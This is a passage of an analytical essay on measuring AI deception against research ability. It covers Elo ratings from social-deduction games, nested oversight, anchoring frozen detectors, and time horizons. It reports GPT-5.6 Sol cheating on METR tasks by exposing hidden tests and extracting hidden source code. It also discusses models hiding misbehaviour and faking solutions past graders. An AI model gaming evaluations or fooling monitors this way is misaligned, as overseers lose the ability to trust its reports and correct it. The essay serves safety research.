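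Those figures are much less certain than their decimal places suggest. A 400-point gap is wider than the whole range of models in the experiments, so at least one model in the calculation has to be weaker or stronger than any tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that scaling laws for training compute may break down outside the observed range. There is far less evidence for the oversight slopes than for those laws, which have held across six orders of magnitude of model size.

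Small errors in a slope also have large effects on the predicted win rate when capabilities differ by 400 points. Suppose a deceiver and detector of equal capability would each win half the time. If the deceivers' slope is 0.5, a 400-point lead in capability raises the deceiver's rating by 200 points, and the detector wins 24% of the time. If the slope is 0.85, the detector wins 12% of the time. Fourteen models that scatter by 50 points around a line would barely be enough to tell those slopes apart.

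Debate's 51.7% is the highest estimate but also the least impressive, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Engels and colleagues point this out and add that random players almost never win the other games. The second claim seems to be wrong for Mafia. With random choices, as in the simplified game described earlier, the villagers win 37.5% of games that open with a day and about 47% of games that open with a night. Weak villagers could therefore do better than 13.5%. Either the line must flatten out before it gets that low, or the villagers are so easily misled that they would do better to ignore what the other players say.

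The nested results are also in some tension with the flat lines, because in Debate and Wargames the best number of steps rises with the general gap. If deceivers gained nothing from general capability, the first detector would catch the final deceiver as easily as a weaker one, and extra steps would only add chances to fail. The deceivers' lines in the calculation must therefore slope upward at least slightly. If the slopes are small, most of the difficulty in Wargames comes from the first detector's weakness and the rules of the game rather than from the deceiver's 400-point lead.

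The calculation also treats the checks as independent, but Engels and colleagues tested only single steps. One style of deception might get past several detectors in a row, particularly if they came from the same company and had the same blind spots. A later check could also catch a problem that an earlier one had missed.

Even accurate estimates would cover only one attempt at nested oversight, and a company might need to repeat the process for each new generation of models. If any failure meant losing control permanently, the chance of still being in control would shrink with every attempt. It would fall to about half after one attempt if the success rate were 51.7%, or after 69 attempts if the rate were 99%.

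## Comparing ratings across model generations when opponents also improve

Elo ratings can't show whether a new generation of models deceives better than the old one if each generation plays only against itself. Suppose deceivers and detectors both improve by 200 points in a year. The gaps between their ratings stay the same, and so do the predicted win rates. If the organisers set the average rating to 1500 each year, the new ratings will look just like the old ones.

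A deceiver's win rate also depends on the strength of its opponents. A deceiver rated 1600 beats detectors rated 1400 in 76% of games. If the organisers replace those detectors with ones rated 1700, it wins only 36%, though its skill hasn't changed.

Suppose deceiver A is rated 1600 in the 2025 pool and deceiver B is rated 1600 in the 2026 pool, and that the detectors in both pools average 1500. Each deceiver wins 64% of its games. With no games linking the two pools, B could be much better than A or much worse. But if A plays the 2026 detectors and wins 36% of the time, its rating on the 2026 scale is 1400. B is therefore 200 points better than A, and the 2026 detectors are 200 points better than the 2025 ones. About 400 such games would be enough to estimate the difference to within about 35 points.

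### Both roles improve in Hoodwinked

An early experiment shows the same thing with real games. In *Hoodwinked*, O'Gara (2023) had language models play a text game in which a killer and several innocent players share a locked house. The innocents search for a key. After each murder, the survivors talk and then vote on whom to banish. The experiment used four OpenAI models, the GPT-3 versions Ada and Curie and the newer GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each game, one model played the killer and one played all the innocents, with 50 or 100 games for each of the 16 pairings.

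If we group the models into an older pair and a newer pair, and average the published results, the innocents banished the killer this often:

| | Older innocents | Newer innocents |
|---|---|---|
| Older killers | 44% | 70% |
| Newer killers | 20% | 40% |

Killers gained about 210 Elo points at avoiding banishment between generations, and innocents gained about 175 at banishing them. The difference between those gains is small enough to be luck. Someone who tested each generation only against itself would miss both of these large improvements, because the banishment rate in those games only fell from 44% to 40%.

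O'Gara's main result is that the more advanced model was the better killer in 18 of 24 comparisons. In each comparison, both killers face the same innocent model, so neither has stronger opponents than the other. But 16 of the 18 successes came from comparing GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with an older model. When both killers came from the older pair or both from the newer pair, the more advanced one did better in only two of eight comparisons, and GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on most measures. The results look more like a single jump between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 than a steady rise with capability.

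There is some evidence that the more advanced killers were more persuasive in discussion. They killed in front of a witness about as often as the less advanced ones (20% of murders, against 21%), but players who hadn't seen the murder, and had to rely on the discussion, were less likely to vote against the more advanced killer in 19 of the 24 comparisons. However, the more advanced killers also tended to let more innocents escape, which counts as a win for the innocents, so a killer can avoid banishment and still lose.

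### The *Among Us* ratings

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso avoided the problem of separate pools by having older and newer models play in the same games. They ran 2,054 games of *Among Us* with 18 models, at a cost of about $2,000. As described earlier, each game had five crewmates and two impostors, and ratings started at 1500 with a K of 32. The researchers assigned models to seats at random. If the seats were evenly shared, each model played an impostor about 230 times and a crewmate about 570 times.

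Reasoning models got much higher ratings as impostors than the other models did, but they were no better as crewmates. Companies train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. In the conference version of the paper, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso therefore describe the finding in terms of training, saying that models trained this way are "comparatively much better at producing deception than detecting it". When they plotted both ratings against the models' release dates, newer models had higher deception ratings, but detection ratings showed no such trend. This comparison between generations is fair because all the models shared one pool.

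Another 400 games used only two models, with one model filling all the seats on each side. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was the better impostor, and Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4 was the better crewmate.

The ratings are hard to determine exactly because the paper gives them in plots, without a table. The deception axis runs from about 1500 to 1900 in one plot and from about 1350 to 1650 in another, although both plots use the same games. The order of the models is probably more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

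The second of those plots shows deception ratings against detection ratings, with a reference line of slope 1 through the average of each. A model above the line has a higher deception rating, relative to the average, than detection rating. The reasoning models tend to fall above the line.

The plot can only show which models lean towards deception compared with the rest of the pool, not whether language models in general are better at deceiving than at detecting. The line passes through the averages, so if some models are above it, others must be below it. If every model became 200 points better at deceiving and no better at detecting, the line would move up 200 points with them and the plot would look the same.

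A slope of 1 also treats a point of deception rating as equal to a point of detection rating, which is doubtful when the teams differ in size. Suppose there are two impostors and five crewmates, a team's strength is the average of its members' strengths, and a model is 200 points better than average in both roles. If its teammates are average, it makes the impostors 100 points stronger but the crew only 40 points stronger. Its ratings would settle at about 100 points above average for deception and 40 for detection, so it would appear above the line even though it is equally good at both.

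This could explain why the plot's deception axis covers about 300 points and its detection axis only about 150, but it can't easily explain the whole result. Sharing a team with four others should shrink the reasoning models' advantage as crewmates without removing it, and a 40-point advantage should be visible in the average of several models with about 570 games each. The games between Llama and Phi-4 are also evidence against it, because one model filled every seat on a side and the smaller one was still the better crewmate. But these are only two models, from different companies, so the result may be due more to other differences between them than to size.

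### Why other studies find the opposite

Milkowski and Weninger write that similar asymmetries appear in Avalon, Werewolf and Hoodwinked. But the two roles gained about equally in O'Gara's results, and the findings of Engels and colleagues in Mafia also conflict with the claim. The results of two newer studies of *Among Us* itself also conflict with those of Golechha and Garriga-Alonso.

Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, ran more than 8,700 games with 21 models. Before and after each discussion, the software asked players how likely each of the others was to be an impostor. Their answers can be used to score detection by how accurate a player's beliefs are, and deception by how the beliefs change, regardless of who wins. Among the open-weight models, detection improved with size but deception didn't.

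In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a three-dimensional version of the game in Minecraft for models that can process images. In each match, one model played both impostors and one model played all six crewmates. Each of the 12 models played as the impostors against every model, including itself, for 1,152 matches in total. A model's win rate as an impostor correlated with its win rate as a crewmate at +0.71, so models that were good at one role were usually good at the other.

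| Study | Who plays the detectors | What improves |
|---|---|---|
| O'Gara | One model in every seat | Both roles, about equally |
| Golechha and Garriga-Alonso | Random mix of models | Deception |
| Engels and colleagues (Mafia) | One model in every seat | Both roles, detection faster |
| Mirakhor | One model in every seat | Detection |
| Ahn and colleagues | One model in every seat | Strong models do well in both roles |

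Only one of these main results favours deceivers, and it comes from the only study that mixed different models among the detectors, as we'd expect if weak teammates were hiding the gains of strong crewmates. The five studies differ in too many other ways to establish this. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's design could test it directly by filling all five crewmate seats with the same model, and repeating this for each of the 18 models.

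Reasoning training is another possible explanation. None of the models in the Mafia games was a reasoning model, whereas reasoning models had the highest deception ratings in *Among Us*. Reasoning at length may help an impostor more than a crewmate, because an impostor can plan when to kill and what story to tell, while a crewmate can only work with what it has seen and heard. If so, both results could be right for the models they covered. A good test would have the same model play each role against the same opponents, with its reasoning switched on and with it switched off.

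How the players win also matters. Ahn and colleagues ran another 192 matches to test different versions of the software that runs the agents. Crewmates won 105 of them, but only seven by voting out the impostors and the other 98 by finishing their tasks first.

Impostors can win without persuading anyone. In the round-robin, the three most successful models pretended to do a task 6.6 times as often as the three least successful. Faking tasks is deception, but not the kind that matters when a monitor reads a model's written explanations. In Mirakhor's games, an impostor can also win by surviving until time runs out. Crewmates' ratings correlated at +0.81 with how accurately they identified impostors, while impostors' ratings correlated at only +0.22 with the measure of deception and +0.47 with survival. Using Bradley–Terry or TrueSkill instead of Elo didn't change the pattern.

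Mirakhor's set-up may have made the models' lies more alike. The software gave each impostor a ready-made alibi and a choice of three cover stories after a kill, and blocked self-incriminating statements. With that much help, a poor liar may do nearly as well as a good one. This could partly explain both the weak correlation and the finding that deception didn't improve with model size.

Two findings appear to conflict only because the models faced different kinds of opponents. Mirakhor found that the models best at detecting impostors tended to survive worst as impostors, with a correlation of −0.62, whereas Ahn and colleagues found that strong models did well in both roles. Mirakhor's models played against copies of themselves, so a model that was good at catching impostors made the game harder for its own impostors. In Ahn and colleagues' Minecraft round-robin, all 12 models faced the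 same 12 opponents.

So we can't yet tell from the ratings which role gains faster as models improve. The *Among Us* result is a reason to worry about reasoning models in particular, but it is too weak to support a forecast that detectors will fall behind.

### Holding an opponent fixed

To compare ratings from different years, researchers need an *anchor*, an opponent or group of people that stays the same. The simplest anchor for deception ratings is a frozen detector. If a 2025 model fools it 40% of the time and a 2026 model fools it 60% of the time, the 2026 model is about 140 Elo points better at fooling that detector.

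A frozen detector can't show whether detection has improved, so it is better to keep several old models in each role. Every new model plays against them, and a batch fit puts old and new models on one scale. Open-weight models work well for this because researchers can keep their own copies, whereas a company can withdraw a commercial model at any time. It also helps if the old models have different styles, so that a new deceiver can't gain hundreds of points by exploiting one blind spot.

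Researchers have to freeze an anchor's prompt and its memory and planning software, as well as its model. Ahn and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini play both sides and changed how the crewmates' software handled memory and planning. The impostors' win rate fell from 60% to 25%, a drop of about 260 Elo points, even though the model stayed the same. If the organisers improved an anchor's prompt or memory from one year to the next, every new deceiver would seem to have got worse.

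People are the most meaningful anchor, since the main worry is models deceiving people. They are also expensive and harder to hold fixed. One group of volunteers may be better at detecting deception than another, and people who read a lot of AI-written text may learn to recognize its patterns. Recordings of human games never change, but a recorded player can't answer a question or react to an accusation.

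In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) used a fixed detector to compare games played by a model with recorded games played by people. They ran 35 games of Mafia in which OpenAI's GPT-4o played all ten players, two of them mafiosi. The agents could choose when to speak, as people do in a group chat. The human games were 28 that people had played online for an earlier study. The detector was GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which they asked to name the two mafiosi from each transcript. They gave it each game several times, cut off at the end of a different day each time, with the roles of eliminated players removed.

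| | Games played by GPT-4o | Games played by people |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one mafioso | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| The same, by guessing at random | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Named both mafiosi | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| The same, by guessing at random | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people do, but the evidence is thin. The first row compares 111 partial transcripts with 87, and luck alone could easily produce a difference of six points even if each transcript came from a separate game. In fact, up to four come from the same game. Guessing is also slightly easier in the human games, which had fewer players on average. The detector beat guessing by 14.5 points on the models' games and 18.3 points on the human ones, so the gap shrinks to about four points. On the fourth day the order reversed, with 78% for the models and 62.5% for people, although only 17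 games lasted that long.

### What a fixed detector hides

Even a large difference between the two sets of games might have arisen because the detector, GPT-4-Turbo, is worse at identifying a liar in a very long transcript. The GPT-4o players wrote about 110 words per message, while the people wrote about six. The models also sent more messages, so one of their games ran to roughly 30,000 words, compared with about 430 for a human game.

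Kao and colleagues reply that the detector did better when it read more days of a game, so the length can't have overwhelmed it. But each extra day adds votes and deaths as well as words, so the improvement doesn't show that the detector would do equally well whether the same game took up 430 words or 30,000. A fairer test would be to shorten the models' messages to human length, keep their content, and run the detector again.

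The detector's score also depends on the innocent players, because the detector has to tell a mafioso from the bystanders in the same game. A mafioso is safer among bystanders who behave suspiciously. The transcripts also include the votes, and in one of GPT-4-Turbo's explanations, several votes against a player are part of the reason for suspecting him. If human bystanders vote more shrewdly than GPT-4o bystanders, the detector will do better on human games, even if the human mafiosi lie just as well.

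A bias like this may not matter much when the deceivers are similar, since it will affect them all in roughly the same way, but it matters a great deal when comparing generations. If next year's models write shorter messages, their ratings against GPT-4-Turbo could fall even as they get better at lying.

A fixed detector also becomes useless once every deceiver beats it nearly every time, because it then takes too many games to tell the deceivers apart. This happens sooner in a guessing task like Kao and colleagues', where a detector that is only guessing still names at least one mafioso about 38% of the time. A more skilful liar can lower that figure only by making an innocent player look guilty.

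Golechha and Garriga-Alonso call their deception rating "unbounded" and argue that games of this kind don't become obsolete as fixed tests do, because the players have no ceiling. That is true only while the opponents keep improving, because a frozen opponent limits how much skill the rating can measure. But changing the opponents shifts the scale, so the same rating can represent different levels of skill in different model generations.

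Organisers usually replace the anchor before it stops being useful. They introduce a stronger detector while the old one still wins a fair share of its games, and have both play the same deceivers, which places the new detector on the old scale. Each replacement adds some error. If each is accurate to within 35 points, the total after four is accurate to within about 70. The two detectors also need similar blind spots. Otherwise the deceivers may rank differently against the new detector, and no single adjustment to the scale will fix that.

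Developers can also spoil an anchor by training against it. A model that has practised on a frozen detector thousands of times may learn tricks that work only on that detector, and its rating will rise much faster than its ability to deceive new opponents. Organisers can reduce this risk by keeping some anchors secret and checking whether gains against the public anchors also appear against the secret ones.

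## What an absolute score for research ability measures

Research tasks don't adapt to the models that attempt them, so research ability looks easier to compare across years than deceptive skill. Researchers measure this ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, an index that combines many test results, or the share of a company's research that AI does. But a model that can fool whoever checks its work can raise any of these scores without getting better at research.

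### Time horizons

A *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best-known estimates come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives each model software tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person ten hours, even if it finishes them much faster. The horizon is therefore different from how long the model runs, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

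The horizon is shorter if we require a higher success rate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) put the then-leading model's 80% horizon at 1 hour and 10 minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview later reached a 50% horizon of "at least" 16 hours. Anthropic makes Claude, but METR produced the estimate and described it as near the upper end of what its tasks can measure.

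Unlike an Elo rating, a time horizon has a natural zero and a familiar unit, hours. But METR's estimates apply to the kind of work in its tasks, and a model's horizon could be much shorter for other kinds of research.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks, is useful for only a few years at most. Early models score close to zero on it and later ones get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index to get around this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the model behind it:

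score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The formula is the Elo curve with a benchmark in place of the opponent, or Rasch's model of test-takers with a slope added.

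Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. The formula then predicts these scores on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and on an invented benchmark that is harder and has a steeper slope:

| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (D = 0, α = 1) | 83% | 93% |
| Invented benchmark (D = 2.1, α = 3) | 18% | 84% |

Like the Elo scale, this one has an arbitrary zero. Its unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every C and D and halving every slope would leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fix the zero and the unit by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, and Epoch rescales the scores again for its published index. A capability of 2.65 therefore means as little on its own as an Elo rating of 1500.

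The index is still an absolute score, because the release of GPT-5 doesn't change WinoGrande's questions or how many of them GPT-4 can answer.

An old model's index value can still change a little even though its abilities haven't, because Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible pairings. They suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet done well. Splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would also double its weight, much as copies of a detector distort Elo ratings.

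A single number also hides differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its index value predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test involving images. A company interested in research ability might therefore prefer an index built only from research tasks.

To make the index easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's results. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The most capable models were gaining about 0.55 units a year on the index. By the researchers' formula, that multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 each year, doubling it roughly every four months.

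METR used Epoch's index in a review of Anthropic's internal data in November 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The reviewers were independent, but the data came from Anthropic, which also redacted much of the report. The estimate covers progress by the whole company, including its staff and computers, so it doesn't measure how well Claude does research.

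Other capability indices are partly relative, including the Chatbot Arena ratings that Engels and colleagues used. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, gave the largest weight in its June index, 20%, to an Elo rating for professional work. A panel of leading AI models judges the work, and the scale sets human performance at 1000. Claude Fable 5 scored 1818, which under the usual Elo formula would mean the panel preferred its work to a person's about 99% of the time. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis re-anchored the scale to keep ratings more stable as it added new models. A score like this could rise because a model had learned what the judges like, so it is a poor fixed reference point for measuring deception.

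### The share of research that AI does

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At level AL0, AI does none of the work. At AL3 it does large portions of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 no human is involved. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

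Anthropic reported these figures itself, and Claude did the grading. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how much of each kind of work AI was doing, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method.

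The share of work that AI leads can also change when the model doesn't. Suppose a company has 100 research tasks and AI leads 26 of them. Those tasks now cost less, so the company does three times as many of them and the same number of the others. AI now leads 78 of 152 tasks, or 51%, so its share has almost doubled with no improvement in ability. The share could also fall if the staff took on harder projects.

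AI can do a large share of the work without producing an equally large speed-up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of that code has become the bottleneck. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI eliminates that half, the project goes only twice as fast. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* instead measures how much faster a company's employees would have to work without AI to be as useful as they are with it. Even a fivefold acceleration by this measure wouldn't make research five times faster, because experiments also need computing power.

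*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but notes that OpenAI's 81-page document about the model doesn't mention this. Asking staff how much AI helps them isn't an easy fix, because it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys, according to earlier research cited in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

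All this makes the share of work useful for tracking what a company has handed over to AI, but not for measuring what a model can do.

### How cheating changed one model's time horizon

Time horizons avoid most of these problems, but they still rely on someone noticing when a model cheats instead of doing the task. METR (2026) counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than it had with any other public model tested with the same agent software. In one case, the model's trial submissions contained code that revealed the task's hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

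The model's time horizon depended heavily on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Excluding attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative ones for a capable model. Counting those attempts as failures could make the horizon too short, because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks honestly. It could also leave the horizon too long, because METR could only penalise the cheating it found.

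Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of tasks honestly and fakes solutions to another 40%. If the grader catches 90% of the fakes, the model scores 34%. If the grader catches half, the model scores 50%, and if it catches none, the model scores 70%. The model and tasks are the same in all three cases, so the research score is partly relative to the grader's ability to detect fakes.

This is especially awkward when the aim is to find out whether models will be able to do useful research before they can deceive successfully. A model that gets better at hiding its cheating will get a higher research score, even if its research is no better. Research ability could then seem to be improving faster than deception when the improvement was actually in deception.

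A fall in the rate of detected cheating would be ambiguous too. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly. METR judged that the model's abilities in software and research weren't far beyond those of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the published summary, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

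### Completing tasks and producing research

Even a model that never cheats can complete every task in a project without producing research that experts accept. Kirgis and colleagues tested this with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Those researchers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. Since the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't have looked up or memorised the findings.

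One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables is given data that no longer resembles the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and extra computing power for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The researchers had to fix one bug in the agent software and extend the deadline, and asked for a more readable draft. But the original authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

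The agents' early ideas resembled the authors', but the agents abandoned these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that none would work, which one of the authors called "a huge leap". When reviewers criticised the design of the research, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. Each agent used less than half of its budget for model use. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, so better fraud detection wouldn't have changed the result.

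Two papers are a very small sample. The authors knew that AI had written the work they were grading, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. But the agents raised many of the authors' main criticisms when reviewing their own work. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software failed in similar ways.

That repeat doesn't contradict GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, whereas Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that even 270 hours is less than seven full-time weeks. More importantly, the agents could do the parts of the project that software can check, but they were poor at choosing convincing evidence and recognising when to start again. A horizon based on checkable tasks could therefore grow a lot without much improvement in these skills.

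### Reviewers as detectors

Conference reviewers are another kind of grader, and they are not very consistent. NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting 20 gives an 88% chance that at least one is accepted.

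AI reviewers don't necessarily solve this. One of the tools in the shadow evaluations recommended accepting early drafts that the others criticised heavily, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in any round of revision. It may have recognised poor research, or it may reject everything. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell which, because both papers were bad. Finding out would require testing the reviewer on good papers too, just as measuring a detector's false-alarm rate requires honest cases.

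Expert judgement is still the best available evidence about open-ended research. But anyone who reports a score based on it should name the graders and state how long they had, because a model that writes persuasively might persuade a hurried reviewer to accept a weak result, but not someone who has spent months on the same question.

### Which research scores can stay fixed

A fixed score is best suited to tasks where a machine can measure the result directly. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, the aim is to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Organisers can rerun the submitted code on a clean computer, time it, and test the trained model on text the agent has never seen. The agent's description of its method has no effect on the measured time. Kirgis and colleagues list the speedrun among the tasks where agents have reportedly beaten a human baseline.

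Automatic scoring alone doesn't make a measure fixed, though. METR's tasks had hidden automatic tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to expose them. The checks have to run where the model can't reach them, and they have to measure the result people want, rather than something that usually accompanies it.

These tasks also stop measuring improvement once every model passes them, just as a frozen detector does once every deceiver beats it. For example, CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper from the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to mastering the benchmark fifteen months later. Epoch's method helps because it can link an old benchmark to a harder one through models that have taken both.

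Later use is the other good check. If a model produces a method that is supposed to halve the computing power needed to train AI systems, other people can adopt it and see whether they save that much. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, as well as the share of AI-written work that turns out to have defects. An exaggerated result is much less likely to survive later use than a single review, but a well-hidden fault might still go unnoticed if nobody ever triggers it.

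Evidence from later use arrives slowly and is hard to trace to one model. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, but their estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold. A modest contribution from one AI system would be undetectable in estimates that uncertain. Later use is therefore better for judging individual discoveries than for measuring overall progress.

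Both kinds of check are harder to apply to safety research, which matters most for the plan to have AI help make its successors safe. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems may hide their misbehaviour, which makes it difficult to tell whether a safety method has worked. Some safety research is easier to check. For example, in experiments where a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one, researchers can score the stronger model automatically. But if someone proposes a method for removing hidden goals from a model, the obvious test is to look for hidden goals afterwards, and the result is only as reliable as the method used to detect them.

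## Putting deceptive skill and research ability on one scale

A deception rating of 1600 can't be ranked above or below a research score of 150, because the order of the two numbers depends on how each scale is set. Suppose one model has both scores. If the organisers of the games subtract 1500 from every rating, the predicted win rates stay the same, but the model's deception rating becomes 100, which is less than 150. If the makers of the research index instead multiply every score by 20, the model's research score becomes 3000, which is more than 1600. Either change reverses the order of the two numbers, even though the model is the same.

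The psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed a rule that excludes such comparisons. As *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains his view, inches and centimetres are equally legitimate units of length, so we should use only statistics that don't depend on which unit we choose.

Comparing percentage growth doesn't help, because the percentage for a deception rating depends on the arbitrary number at which players start. If a rating rises from 1500 to 1650 in a year while the research time horizon doubles, the rating has grown by 10% and the time horizon by 100%. If the organisers had started every player at 100 instead of 1500, the same improvement in deception would be a rise from 100 to 250, or 150%. A scale with a true zero doesn't solve the problem either. Time horizons are in hours, and *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) measures the difficulty of sequence problems in bits, but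 no number of hours or bits is equal to a deception rating.

Temperature scales also differ in zero and unit, but we can convert between them because they measure the same thing. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), a chapter on linking scores from different school tests, notes that someone used to Fahrenheit can use the conversion formula to see that 30 degrees Celsius is hot, not two degrees below freezing. Deceiving and doing research are different skills, so we can link their scales only by finding out how good particular models are at each.

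### Which comes first

To compare deceptive skill and research ability meaningfully, researchers need to choose a detector, a success rate against it and a research standard, then see whether models reach the research standard or that success rate first. For example, will some model reproduce the results of 80% of a fixed set of papers before any model gets hidden faults past a particular monitor 10% of the time? The answer depends only on the order of these two events, so changing the zero or unit of either scale can't affect it.

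Carlsmith makes a similar comparison in *AI for AI safety*. He describes a "sweet spot" in which models are capable enough to radically improve safety work but cannot disempower humanity, given people's countermeasures. Better countermeasures make the sweet spot larger. He doesn't assume one will exist, since models might become able to disempower humanity before they become useful enough. Fooling an overseer is much easier than disempowering humanity, so a model could pass a deception threshold and still be in the sweet spot.

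No published study appears to have made this comparison for deception and research. *DecepEval* comes close by plotting deception against capability scores, but it measures how often models attempt deception rather than how often they fool a detector. Researchers could make the comparison in at least four ways.

### Fixing the detector

The most direct way is to freeze a detector and a set of research tasks, and run every new model against both. The results might look like this:

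| Model, in order of release | Research tasks solved | How often it fools the detector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2% |
| B | 35% | 4% |
| C | 60% | 9% |
| D | 80% | 30% |

If useful research means solving half the tasks and dangerous deception means fooling the detector 10% of the time, useful research comes first, because C reaches the research threshold and only D reaches the deception threshold. If the company can't accept a model fooling the detector even 3% of the time, dangerous deception comes first, because B already reaches that rate.

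This method needs no common scale or formula. It assumes that the frozen detector resembles the one the company will use, that the models try equally hard in both tests, and that the models can't fake the research results. A detector from 2025 would probably make deception seem to arrive earlier than it really does, because companies should have better detectors by the time models can do useful research. Researchers could instead follow a fixed rule, such as using the best detector the company trusts when each model comes out. Either way, they learn which threshold comes first only once a model has passed one of them.

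Realistic exercises inside a company could show that the results don't apply there. If models fooled the company's real reviewers and monitors much more often than they fooled the test detector, the order in the table would be of little use to the company. The order would be just as unhelpful if a second detector of similar overall strength reversed it.

### Plotting both skills against general capability

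Engels and colleagues plotted deception and detection ratings against one general capability index. Researchers could add research scores to the same plot and compare the capability at which models meet the research standard with the capability at which they start to fool the detector. They could also extend the lines to forecast both points.

The National Research Council calls predicting one test score from another *projection*. The two tests don't have to measure the same thing, but predicting the first score from the second takes a different formula than predicting the second from the first. Suppose research scores and deception ratings have a correlation of 0.8. A model 2 standard deviations above average at research then has a predicted deception rating 1.6 standard deviations above average. But a model 1.6 standard deviations above average at deception has a predicted research score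 only 1.28 standard deviations above average, rather than 2. Predicted scores also vary less than real ones, so this method will tend to underestimate the models that matter most, the unusually good deceivers.

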